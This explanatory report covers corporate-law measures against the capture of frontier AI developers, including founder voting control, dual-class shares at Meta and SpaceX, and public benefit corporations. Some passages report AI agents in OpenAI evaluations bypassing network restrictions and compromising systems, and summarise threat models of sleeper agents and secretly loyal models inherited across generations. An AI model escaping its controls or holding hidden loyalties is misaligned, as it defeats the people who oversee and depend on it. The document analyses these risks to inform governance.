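# Laws on the internal governance of frontier AI companies to prevent their capture

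## What it means to capture an AI company, and how companies are controlled

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify these frontier developers by their revenue and the computing power used in their training runs. In the United States they are business corporations, or parts of one, so ordinary company law determines who gives the orders inside them. Capture occurs when a person or group takes effective control of a company's decisions and can then use the company for ends it was not meant to serve. Lawmakers who want to prevent capture can alter the usual corporate chain of command by limiting founders' votes, vetting new owners, shielding directors from dismissal or putting a committee between the executives and the models.

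### The chain of command in a US corporation

A US corporation exists under the law of one state, which its founders choose. Many large companies choose Delaware. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the board. The board picks officers, such as the chief executive, unless the bylaws (the company's internal rulebook) set another procedure. The officers run the firm from day to day. Shareholders cannot give orders to staff. According to Open Casebook, an online library of law-school materials, management belongs exclusively to the board, and every state has some equivalent of section 141. Shareholders have the most say through the yearly election of directors, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211*.

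Shareholders with a majority of the votes can also remove one director or the whole board, normally without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders need a cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate, also protects a director whom a large enough minority supports. In a company with neither arrangement, a founder who holds 51 per cent of the votes has no authority as a shareholder to tell an engineer to copy a model. But the founder can replace the directors with people who will appoint a chief executive who will give that order.

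A shareholder's voting power can differ from their financial stake. One share carries one vote by default, but the charter (formally the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document) can change this. Faegre Drinker's guide to yearly stockholder meetings uses the example of a charter that gave holders one vote per share for their first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares above that. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in 1977. That charter reduced the voting power of large holders, while dual-class shares, where some shares carry more votes than others, more often increase a founder's voting power.

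A controlling shareholder therefore need not own most of the company. The Delaware Code's rules on transactions with controllers cover anyone who holds a majority of the voting power or has a right, by contract for instance, to choose a majority of the board. They also cover a holder of at least one third of the votes who has managerial authority over the business, if the two together give the holder the same power as a majority of the votes would. A chief executive with 35 per cent of the votes might meet this last test, but a passive fund with the same share would not.

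The charter sets many of these rules, and it is easier to change than its resemblance to a constitution suggests. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* warns students that the charter is not a "forever" contract. To amend it, the board must propose a change and a majority of the outstanding shares must approve it. An amendment can even change the company's purposes. Section 242 of the Delaware Code sets two relevant limits. A class of shares gets its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights, and a charter provision requiring a supermajority for some action can be repealed only by the same supermajority.

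Delaware leaves most of the rest to the companies. The State of Delaware describes its statute as an enabling one with few mandatory terms, including the right to elect directors and to vote on certain major transactions. A Delaware charter determines only which law governs a company's internal affairs, meaning relations among the corporation, its directors and its shareholders. In the State of Delaware's example, a Delaware company with mines in ten other states must still comply with the mining laws that apply there. Federal law can also govern internal affairs. In *Cort v. Ash* (1975), excerpted in Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, the US Supreme Court left internal affairs to the states "except where federal law expressly requires" otherwise.

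### Four kinds of capture, and two things that resemble it

The difficult words in the definition are "not meant to serve". Capture can be legal. A majority holder with a willing board can rewrite the charter's purposes clause to include the new ends, and judging the company by its current charter would then miss the capture. It seems better to compare the company's conduct with the purposes and limits that staff, investors, customers and the public relied on before control changed hands, though people will disagree about what those were.

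A founder or executive trying to capture a company from inside starts with the most power, because they already have authority over staff, computing power and who may use which model. Investors or an acquirer have to buy voting shares or bargain for board seats. A foreign power can do the same through a fund that hides its origin, but it can also recruit an employee or break into the network. US rules for contractors with access to classified information therefore cover foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), not just ownership. The home government needs no shares, since it can pass laws, issue orders, make threats or become a customer the company depends on.

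These categories overlap, since a founder might act with a head of state's blessing, for example. Sorting cases by who takes control is still useful, because a defence against one taker can help another. A golden share, a single share that gives a government a veto over specified decisions, can keep out a foreign buyer, but it also gives the home government influence within the company.

In regulatory capture, by contrast, a firm gains control of its regulator. The two kinds of capture can reinforce each other, since whoever controls a leading developer also controls its lobbying and could use it to press for rules that hold back competitors.

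Capture is harder to distinguish from ordinary mismanagement. Directors owe the corporation fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, and State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains how courts defer to directors who meet them. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess decisions that directors made in good faith and with due care, even if they turn out badly. A board that releases a dangerous model after an honest but poor assessment has managed badly, whereas one that does so because the controlling shareholder wants a favour from a foreign ministry has served someone else's ends.

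OpenAI had a serious failure of oversight in 2026, but it was not capture, because nobody had taken over the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations bypassed network restrictions between May and July. The agents compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

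### Why AI might raise the stakes

Struggles for control of companies are old, and for the most part lawmakers have treated them as the owners' business. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the reason to treat AI companies differently in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their subject is the seizure of a state, and an AI company is one of the places where it could start. The argument has roughly these premises:

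1. AI systems will surpass top human experts in the skills that help someone seize power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. Leaders will be able to replace the people they now depend on with AI systems loyal to them alone.
3. Whoever controls training will be able to build in loyalties that outsiders cannot detect.
4. A few people will have the most powerful systems to themselves.

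From these they conclude that a very small group, perhaps one person, could stage a coup even in an established democracy.

The first premise is a forecast. In April 2025 the three authors thought existing systems were too limited to help a plotter much, but they considered it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years. They estimate that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of copies, if each copy used computation as efficiently as a human brain. The break-ins of 2026 make the hacking part of this premise seem less remote, but they don't support the loyalty part, because the agents involved escaped the controls of the company that ran them.

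The second premise starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Forethought treats this reluctance as one of the main checks on power in history. Inside a company, this check could disappear through a decision that looks routine. In one of the report's scenarios, a developer builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits as well, but management objects that these would harm productivity and gets its way. The company's new AI workforce will then carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal.

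A chief executive might tell that workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to its successor, until secretly loyal models were running government offices or weapons. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. As of 2025, such deception was basic, easy to discover and technically laborious to produce, but nobody knows whether detection will keep pace as deception improves.

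For the fourth premise, Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. First, rising costs, AI that speeds up AI research, and government centralisation could each reduce the number of leading developers. Second, developers' employees now commonly use "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards, but companies will probably restrict access to these as models grow more dangerous. Those restrictions may not apply to leaders. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity or legal liability, and a head of state on grounds of national security.

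Loyal or secretly loyal AI systems lead to a coup mainly if governments and armies have deployed them widely. A coup by hacking also depends on wide deployment, since the plotter needs automated forces to seize. Exclusive access to AI could be enough without such deployment if it allowed a rapid, secret build-up of weapons, but that assumes much more about what AI will be able to do. The case for governing AI companies' internal affairs can rest on a weaker conclusion. If a company's leader needs fewer people's cooperation to carry out a decision, formal control over the company matters more and staff are less able to act as an informal check. This follows from the second premise alone, whether or not anyone ever attempts a coup.

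### Objections

Companies do not usually overthrow governments, as Davidson concedes in a 2025 interview on episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He describes the corporate route as the more speculative one. His precedents are mostly rich US firms in very poor countries, most famously the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic". He knows of no weapons manufacturer that has tried to overthrow a government, although these companies make everything an army needs. He suggests two reasons: somebody else's soldiers have to use the weapons, and several suppliers would have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and concentration of AI development in perhaps one, two or three companies could remove the second.

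That last step is a prediction, and the evidence so far is mixed. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only three companies had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Yet in October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues still described a race among several laboratories, none of which could slow the others. While that race lasts, rivals are a real check on what a captured company could do to the outside world, but much less of a check on who controls the company.

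Executives could replace staff who might refuse or leak, or give their work to AI systems that do not object. But replacement takes time, and in the interview Davidson acknowledged that much could go wrong meanwhile. The plotters would ideally want both the people who shape a model's character and the people who test it, although access to the testers' code might substitute for including the testers. Training records would survive, and someone could invent a better test five years later and run it on stored copies of the model. Military contractors would review designs, and an arsenal run by hundreds of different systems might be impossible to control from one place. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that a company that can train a model to hide its loyalties has reason to fear that the model is hiding other loyalties from the company. Davidson was not convinced that this fear would stop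 a determined plotter, but he agreed that it would make a worried company hesitate.

A head of state faces fewer of these obstacles, because he can openly claim that government AI should obey him. Davidson sees considerations on both sides and does not settle which route is more likely. This is a problem for legislators, because an obvious way to restrain a founder is to give the government more power over the company, which could help a head of state capture it.

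Criminal law already forbids coups, hacking, and much else that a plotter would need to do. But it works by threatening punishment afterwards, and a successful coup leaves nobody in a position to punish. Some of the preparatory steps may also be legal. Forethought gives the example of inserting secret loyalties, which might not be illegal in itself and would need its own prohibition. Criminal law still deters, but it deters best when prosecutors find out early, which depends on someone inside the company knowing about the plot and having the courage to report it.

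### Why company promises may not be enough

Even if a developer voluntarily adopts good rules, such as an independent safety board, logs of who uses which model, or a charter clause about the public interest, the people those rules restrain can repeal them. Officers can change an internal policy. Amending the charter requires the board and a majority of the votes, but a controlling shareholder casts those votes and can replace a board that refuses to propose the change.

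A company can bind itself more tightly by requiring, in its charter, 75 per cent of the votes to abolish the safety board or to repeal that requirement. A founder with 60 per cent could then do neither alone. A special class of shares can serve the same purpose if its holders support the safeguard. Voluntary governance therefore deserves more credit than it sometimes gets. But someone with control has to want these protections, investors have to accept them, and they can be removed if the holders of the blocking votes sell or change their minds. Even weak safeguards may do some good, because, Forethought argues, many would-be plotters are opportunists who would act only if they already had the means. Forethought also recommends a set of controls on access to models for developers to adopt, and ranks the possible forms of such rules from company policies, which are easy to adopt and remove,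 to laws, which are hard to adopt and remove.

Besides permanence, a statute adds a person outside the company with the power to enforce the rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They describe three steps, from publication by the company, to a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop the company, to a law "which makes these arrangements stick". For now they ask only for publication, because one laboratory can begin without waiting for the rest. They point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the supervised and that statute later made it binding, which suggests that voluntary rules often become the basis for law.

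A statute also puts the same burden on competitors. A developer that makes its chief executive wait for a second signature moves a little more slowly than a rival without the rule. A law removes that disadvantage only within its territory. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that a perceived need to keep ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down, and burdensome governance rules will meet the same objection. Permanence is also a drawback, since a badly designed rule is as hard to remove as a good one. And the legislature can still repeal the statute, which matters most when the home government is attempting the capture.

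### Three test cases

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control exists only where an identifiable person can notice that something is badly wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo what was done, and where that person faces consequences for failing to act. Any legal check can be tested against this standard, and three hypothetical cases show how much ordinary company law does not cover.

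In the first, a founder is chief executive and holds 55 per cent of the votes. She orders the security team to put a copy of the newest model on her own servers, without safeguards or logs, saying that the restrictions slow her work. The engineers can detect the problem because they make the copy, and they can object to their managers, but the managers report to her. The board has the authority to stop her, but she can use her votes to replace its members. A shareholder could bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the corporation's behalf, but would first have to learn of the copy, which by then might be impossible to recover.

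The second case is a fund with undisclosed ties to a foreign state that buys 20 per cent of the votes, receives one of nine board seats and offers to pay for the next data centre. Delaware law would not treat the fund as a controlling stockholder, because it holds less than one-third of the votes and has no right to choose most of the board. The definition does not consider nationality. The fund may still have influence, because its director sits in on confidential discussions and the other eight know that its money would pay for the data centre. This danger builds up slowly, and there may be no single decision for anyone to challenge.

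In the third, a government that buys a developer's models demands, on grounds of national security, that the company remove the safeguards that make those models refuse certain tasks. The government can do this without owning shares or controlling votes. A contract may help the company for a while because, as Forethought notes, governments cannot change a supplier's terms of service unilaterally, but they can take their business elsewhere or change the law. The demand may also be proper. Some safeguards will obstruct lawful defence work, and an elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to decide what the country's defence requires. A board that refused every such demand would be substituting its own judgment for the public's. The company needs someone who can find out whether the order is lawful before the company obeys it, and who does not owe their job to the official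 who gave it.

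## Founder voting control and the legal limits on it

A founder can hold a majority of a company's votes without owning a majority of its shares. Many US technology companies have dual-class shares, which typically give founders and other insiders 10 or even 20 votes per share and ordinary shareholders one. Companies present this structure as a way for founders to pursue a long-term vision, while critics object that it makes founders less accountable, according to a February article on SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI (Fortune, 2026).

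### How 9 per cent of the shares can carry half the votes

Suppose a founder holds a fraction f of a company's equity, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder then has 10f votes for every 1 − f votes that the others have, so the founder's fraction of all votes is

10f / (10f + 1 − f).

If a founder holds a fraction f of the equity in ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder has half the votes when 10f = 1 − f, which gives f = 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. A founder with 5 per cent of the equity has 34 per cent of the votes, and one with 20 per cent has 71 per cent. If the founder's shares carry twenty votes each, the threshold for a majority falls to 1/21 of the equity, or about 4.8 per cent.

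The low threshold matters because frontier AI companies need so much outside money. If a founder starts with 30 per cent of the equity, the company can more than triple its share count by selling one-vote shares, and the founder will still hold a majority of the votes. Selling non-voting shares does not reduce the founder's voting power, however many the company sells.

### What a majority holder can do alone

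A majority holder can replace the board, which usually gives the holder control over the choice of chief executive and changes to the charter. The holder can also block a merger, because a merger needs a majority of the votes.

Controlling shareholders owe fiduciary duties of their own when they use their control. They can usually vote as they like and refuse to sell their shares, but they may not take the company's property for themselves or force it into an unfair deal with another business they own. Delaware law now generally protects a company's deal with its controlling shareholder if either a committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approved it with full information.

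These duties have occasionally limited a founder's control. In 2016 Facebook, now Meta, planned to issue non-voting shares so that Mark Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock while keeping his voting majority. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, days before trial.

Fiduciary duties protect the corporation and its shareholders, so they work better against theft than against capture. A founder who copies a model to her own servers for private use has arguably taken company property. If she has the company sell an unrestricted model to a friendly government at a high price, the shareholders gain, and the directors can defend the sale as a business judgment. The people most threatened by the sale may own no shares and so have no right to sue.

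### Rule 19c-4 and the limits of the SEC's authority

The New York Stock Exchange long required listed companies to give each common share one vote. In 1984 General Motors announced a second class of stock with half a vote per share, and the exchange declined to enforce its rule. Two years later it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, to let it relax the requirement. The SEC responded in July 1988 with Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges from listing the stock of a company that took any action "nullifying, restricting or disparately reducing" the votes of existing shareholders, even if the shareholders had approved it.

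SEC commissioner Richard Roberts explained in *Proxy Reform and Shareholder Voting Rights* (1991) that the rule generally left existing dual-class structures alone and allowed companies to sell low-vote shares in an initial public offering (IPO). People who buy low-vote shares in an IPO can see what they are getting, whereas existing shareholders paid for a vote that they may later lose. Roberts thought that requiring shareholder approval gave existing shareholders too little protection, because insiders may dominate the ballot or small holders may each have little reason to organise resistance.

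The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged Rule 19c-4 and won. Judge Stephen Williams (1990) wrote the federal appeals court's opinion in *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent*. The SEC had relied on its power to amend exchange rules "in furtherance of the purposes" of the Securities Exchange Act, and argued that one of those purposes was fair shareholder voting. The court held that Congress had mainly wanted shareholders to receive honest information before they voted, and that the rule went further by overriding what informed shareholders had chosen. The SEC's reading would also have let it dictate rules on independent directors or shareholder quorums, and so create a federal corporate law by controlling access to the stock market. Williams wrote that if the SEC believed informed voting did not protect shareholders,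 it "must turn to Congress".

The SEC's authority was disputed before the rule existed. In May 1988 Representative John Dingell (1988) wrote to the SEC's chairman that the agency could mandate one share, one vote, though leading members of the Senate banking committee disagreed. The court ruled only on the agency's authority. It did not question whether the rule was wise or whether it should be imposed at federal level, so Congress could still legislate. A regulator that wanted to limit founders' votes at frontier developers would need a statute that clearly gave it that power.

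The standard survived in the stock exchanges' own rules. According to Roberts, the New York Stock Exchange had adopted the exact text of Rule 19c-4 as its own policy while the case was pending, and Nasdaq's parent body did the same for its main market in October 1990. The main exchanges still apply a similar standard. It stops a founder from taking votes away from public shareholders after listing, but lets a founder keep control arranged before the IPO. The standard has no effect on a developer that stays private.

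Law professor Stephen Bainbridge observed in *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19c-4* that shareholders' votes typically do not matter very much, because shareholders decide so few questions. That holds in ordinary years, but in a fight over who runs the company, the election of directors can decide everything else.

### Meta

Meta is a Delaware corporation whose Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Zuckerberg holds most of them. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), Meta reported 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares on 24 April. Class B therefore made up 13.5 per cent of the stock and carried 60.9 per cent of the votes.

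Class B's advantage is larger in practice, because many Class A shareholders do not vote. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, about 80 per cent of Class A shares and nearly all Class B shares were present in person or by proxy, which gave Class B 66 per cent of the votes present (Meta, 2026). A proposal supported by every Class A holder present but opposed by Class B would have lost by almost two to one.

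Shareholders have nevertheless kept asking for change. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a proposal listed by the investor network PRI, asks the board to plan a move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, also listed by PRI, asks the company to publish voting results separately for each class from 2027. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged other shareholders to support disclosure by class. Disclosure would not reduce Zuckerberg's power, but it would show when most independent shareholders had opposed him, which outsiders can now only estimate.

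Delaware sets no minimum stake for a derivative suit. A Meta shareholder with a single share can bring one if they owned it at the time of the alleged wrong and persuade the court that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. It is a Texas corporation, and Elon Musk is its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. The cover of its preliminary prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026), put his share of the votes after the offering at 82.4 per cent. The ownership table put it at 84.4 per cent because it also counts shares he could acquire by exercising options. The offering closed on 15 June, and the underwriters bought all the extra shares they had an option to buy (SpaceX, 2026). The prospectus gives Musk 82.3 per cent of the votes in that case. He has about 46 per cent of the shares, not counting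 his options.

That 46 per cent includes 1.3 billion shares that Musk has not yet earned. According to Meredith Ervine's *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* (2026), a billion of them vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony of a million people on Mars, and the other 300 million depend on market value and on data centres in space. Musk can already vote all of these shares, which carry about a fifth of the company's votes. Without them he would still have about 78 per cent of the votes, but they let him sell more of his other shares and keep his majority.

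The charter also gives Musk control that does not depend on a majority of all the votes. Class B holders, voting alone, elect 51 per cent of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists, so the 9.1 per cent threshold does not apply to those seats. On the prospectus's figures, people other than Musk hold fewer than 500 million Class B shares. He could therefore sell all his shares except 500 million Class B shares, less than 4 per cent of the company, and still choose most of the board.

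Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, so the board cannot dismiss him without his own votes. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the California pension fund CalPERS and two New York officials had objected to the arrangement for this reason.

SpaceX is also a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for one in which a person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Such companies need not have a majority of independent directors, or fully independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. SpaceX plans to use some of these exemptions. The rationale for them is that a majority owner can protect its own interests without independent directors, but they leave minority shareholders and the public with less protection where one person has most of the power. Ending the exemptions would help less than it seems,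 since Musk would still choose the independent directors and could remove them.

Shareholders who go to court face further obstacles. Under a 2025 Texas law, SpaceX requires anyone bringing a derivative suit to hold at least 3 per cent of its shares, alone or in a group. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the expected offering price. Besides Musk, the only holder above this level in the ownership table is Antonio Gracias, a director, through his investment funds. A plaintiff who meets the threshold must also prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. The bylaws send most disputes to the Texas Business Court, with arbitration as a fallback, and rule out class actions and jury trials.

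SpaceX acknowledges that courts might refuse to enforce some of these terms, though a federal district court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company. The charter also allows Musk to compete with SpaceX and to take certain business opportunities elsewhere. If he moved a valuable AI project to another of his companies, a shareholder might struggle to prove that he had breached any duty.

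### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause turns high-vote shares into ordinary ones when a specified event occurs. The trigger can be a set date, the founder's ownership falling below some level, or the founder leaving or dying. SpaceX's Class B shares instead generally become Class A shares when their holder sells or pledges them, or signs away control of their votes. Transfers to family members and for estate planning are among the exceptions, so Musk's voting control could pass to his heirs.

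Research on sunsets is mostly about whether dual-class companies lose value as they age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared the market value, relative to assets, of US dual-class companies from 1980 onwards with that of similar single-class companies. The dual-class companies were worth more on average when they went public, but the premium disappeared within roughly six to nine years. That fits the idea that a founder's vision is most valuable early on, and that being unable to replace the founder does more harm later.

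SEC commissioner Robert Jackson reported a more direct test of sunsets in a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. His staff examined more than 150 dual-class companies that had gone public in the previous 15 years, some with sunsets and some without. The two groups had similar valuations at first, but seven or more years after their IPOs, the companies without sunsets traded at a significant discount to the others.

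Neither comparison proves that sunsets raise value, because founders who accept one may also run their companies differently. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick tried to correct for this kind of selection in *Extreme Governance* (2010), a study of US dual-class companies between 1995 and 2002. They found that company value rose with insiders' share of the profits and fell with their share of the votes. The estimates were similar after the correction but statistically weaker.

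In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon object to setting a fixed date for ending a founder's voting control. They argue that no single period suits every company, and that a founder who is about to lose control may misuse it in the meantime. They prefer that control end when the founder leaves or the founder's stake falls.

All of this evidence concerns returns to shareholders. A captured AI company could be very profitable, so share prices may be a poor guide to whether a rule prevents capture.

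### Possible limits for frontier developers

A mandatory seven-year sunset would have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes in 2019, since Facebook went public in 2012. For SpaceX, it would take effect in 2033. Forethought considered it plausible in 2025 that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years, so a sunset timed from the IPO might take effect only after the most dangerous period. A departure trigger would prevent an heir from inheriting control but would not constrain a founder who stays. An ownership trigger set at 10 per cent would currently affect neither Zuckerberg nor Musk.

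A one-share, one-vote rule would cut Zuckerberg's voting power to about 13 per cent, so he would need other shareholders' support to keep his job. It would affect Musk much less. With 46 per cent of the shares, he would have a majority of the votes present if other holders turned out at the same rate as Meta's Class A shareholders. Even if a law denied votes to his unearned shares, he would have around 40 per cent and remain by far the most powerful shareholder.

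Only a cap on any one holder's votes would reliably end this kind of control. A suitable level would be the share Musk said in 2024 that he wanted at Tesla, about 25 per cent of the votes: "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned", as quoted in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). A legal cap would have to count relatives, trusts and allies who act together as one holder. It would also have to override charter terms like SpaceX's, because a 25 per cent cap on general votes would do little if a separate class of shares still elected most of the board.

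Roberts described a milder rule that the American Stock Exchange once used. High-vote shares could have at most ten times the votes of ordinary shares, and the low-vote class had to be able to elect at least a quarter of the board. SpaceX would meet the first condition but fail the second. Its Class B shares elect some directors alone, and all classes vote together for the rest, but Musk dominates that vote too. Electing a quarter of the board would not let ordinary shareholders stop him, but some directors could then object without risking their seats.

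### Would weaker founders mean safer companies?

Taking votes from founders gives them to investors, who may care less about safety. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms often hold most of the votes in a start-up and can use their board seats to hire and fire its managers. At the software company NetScaler, one firm ended up with 60 per cent and a founder with 3 per cent. If a chief executive wanted to delay a profitable model because it had failed a safety test, investors with that much power could replace her with someone who would release it. A founder with a majority of the votes could refuse.

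High-vote shares can also stop others from capturing the company. A foreign fund that bought Musk's Class B shares would generally receive one-vote shares, so it could not gain his control just by buying his stake. Reducing a founder's voting power without vetting the next-largest shareholders could make it easier for them to take over the company.

A founder's votes belong to her personally and come with no duty to use them for safety. They would protect her just as well if she wanted to release a model early, give a political ally private access to it or fire the team that tested it. Investors would at least have a financial reason to object to some of this. The argument for founder control therefore depends on the founder having good aims and keeping them, and on her successor sharing them, none of which a legislature can assume when writing a general rule.

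Limits on votes would also leave other sources of power in place. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he had no block of founder votes. As Fan and Nguyen recount, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. A chief executive with staff support can sometimes defeat a board without any votes, although he may lose that support. Musk's position at SpaceX does not depend on his staff's support, and that difference matters more if AI systems replace the employees who might object.

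A narrower law could let founders keep their extra votes on mergers and hostile bids, where the case for insulating them from investors is strongest. In votes to remove the chief executive or anyone with authority over model safety, each share would carry one vote, and the law would cap the votes any one holder could cast. A founder could then still reject a buyer who wanted to abandon the company's safety work, but could not use her extra votes to block her own dismissal. Investors could still remove a cautious chief executive, so the law would not protect a safety mission unless someone other than the shareholders also had a say.

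## Public benefit corporations and who can enforce their purpose

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider the public's interests as well as the shareholders'. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the form. A PBC's board can delay the release of a profitable model on safety grounds without breaching its duty to investors. But almost nobody can force a board to do so, and those who could try are mostly large shareholders.

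### How a PBC differs from other organisations

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Cook compared public benefit corporations (PBCs) with ordinary Delaware corporations. Directors of an ordinary corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders. They can spend money on staff, customers or safety only as a means to that end. PBC directors must give weight to such interests for their own sake.

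A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay, and state attorneys general are its main regulators, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026), a yearly survey from New York University's law school. A PBC can sell shares and pay dividends, and Delaware's PBC statute makes no public official responsible for checking that the company serves its purpose.

A company becomes a PBC by including the required language in its charter, and it needs no certification. People often confuse PBCs with B Corps, which are businesses of any legal form that the nonprofit B Lab has certified as meeting its social and environmental standards.

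### Delaware's rules

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter (sections 361 to 368) applies ordinary company law to a PBC except where the subchapter adds to or changes that law, so shareholders elect and remove the directors as usual.

Under section 362, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The safe development of AI would qualify. Section 363 bars nonprofits from merging with PBCs, which prevents one way of moving a charity's assets into a company with investors. Section 364 requires stock certificates to disclose that the company is a PBC.

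The main duty, in Section 365(a), is that directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. The statute doesn't rank these interests or provide a formula for weighing them.

Section 365(b) limits challenges to how directors balance competing interests. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or the company's conduct. Directors also satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if they are informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. A director with a personal stake in a deal loses this protection, but her decision would also be open to challenge at an ordinary corporation.

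Many charters spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director's failure to balance the required interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the charter says otherwise. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict.

Section 366 requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders at least every two years, section 367 restricts who can sue, and section 368 leaves the law for other corporations unchanged.

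### Who can afford to sue

Plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing duty must own, individually or together, at least 2 per cent of the company's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so the $2 million threshold applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

Reuters put OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 at $852 billion. While the company is private, a suit at that valuation needs holders of about $17 billion of stock:

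0.02 × $852 billion = $17.04 billion

If OpenAI listed its shares at the same valuation, plaintiffs would need to hold only $2 million of stock to sue, compared with about $17 billion before a listing. A charity or a group of employees might be able to meet the lower threshold but would have little hope of meeting the higher one. Microsoft, which the Grunin Center says held 27 per cent in October 2025, could sue in either case.

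It used to be less clear which suits the threshold covered. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) provided that holders above it "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", without mentioning other kinds of action. The current text bars "any action" by holders below it. Plaintiffs in a derivative suit must also have owned stock at the time of the alleged wrong, so an activist generally cannot buy $2 million of shares after a bad decision and then sue over it.

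Even with the lower threshold, the public depends on shareholders to sue on its behalf. A shareholder must decide that the public's interest justifies a lawsuit, pay for the case and perhaps accept a lower return if it succeeds. Some foundations and wealthy individuals might do this, but most investors would have more reason to complain that the board had given up too much profit.

A willing plaintiff still has to show that the board balanced the three interests wrongly. Suppose directors read a safety team's warning about a new model, discuss it for an afternoon, record that they considered all three interests, and then release the model. A judge has no common unit for comparing the expected revenue with the risk to people outside the company. Section 365(b) also makes that comparison unnecessary unless the directors had a conflict of interest or were badly informed.

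A dispute with the US Department of War in early 2026 showed how little the duty limits a board's choices. The department offered Anthropic and OpenAI contracts that gave it wide discretion over how to use their models. Anthropic refused, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed after adding a further restriction. The Grunin Center observes that the PBC form did not constrain either decision. A board could defend accepting such a contract as serving an elected government, or refusing it as protecting the people affected.

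### The first court ruling

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, but *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that no case addressed the form directly until Cook's ruling of 29 July 2026. The case was about a change of control.

MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, needed $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to comply with its loan terms. Two investment funds already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its common stock. They offered new money in a deal that would also convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The conversion would bring their stake to nearly 85 per cent. The funds also gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto the hiring or firing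 of managers and changes to the company's governing documents.

Shareholders with more than half the stock asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. Holders of nearly 30 per cent then sued, which met the 2 per cent threshold, but Cook dismissed the case before hearing any evidence. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested, and they mainly complained that it should have searched harder for a better offer. Cook pointed out that this concerned only the shareholders' financial interests. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about the other two interests that directors must balance.

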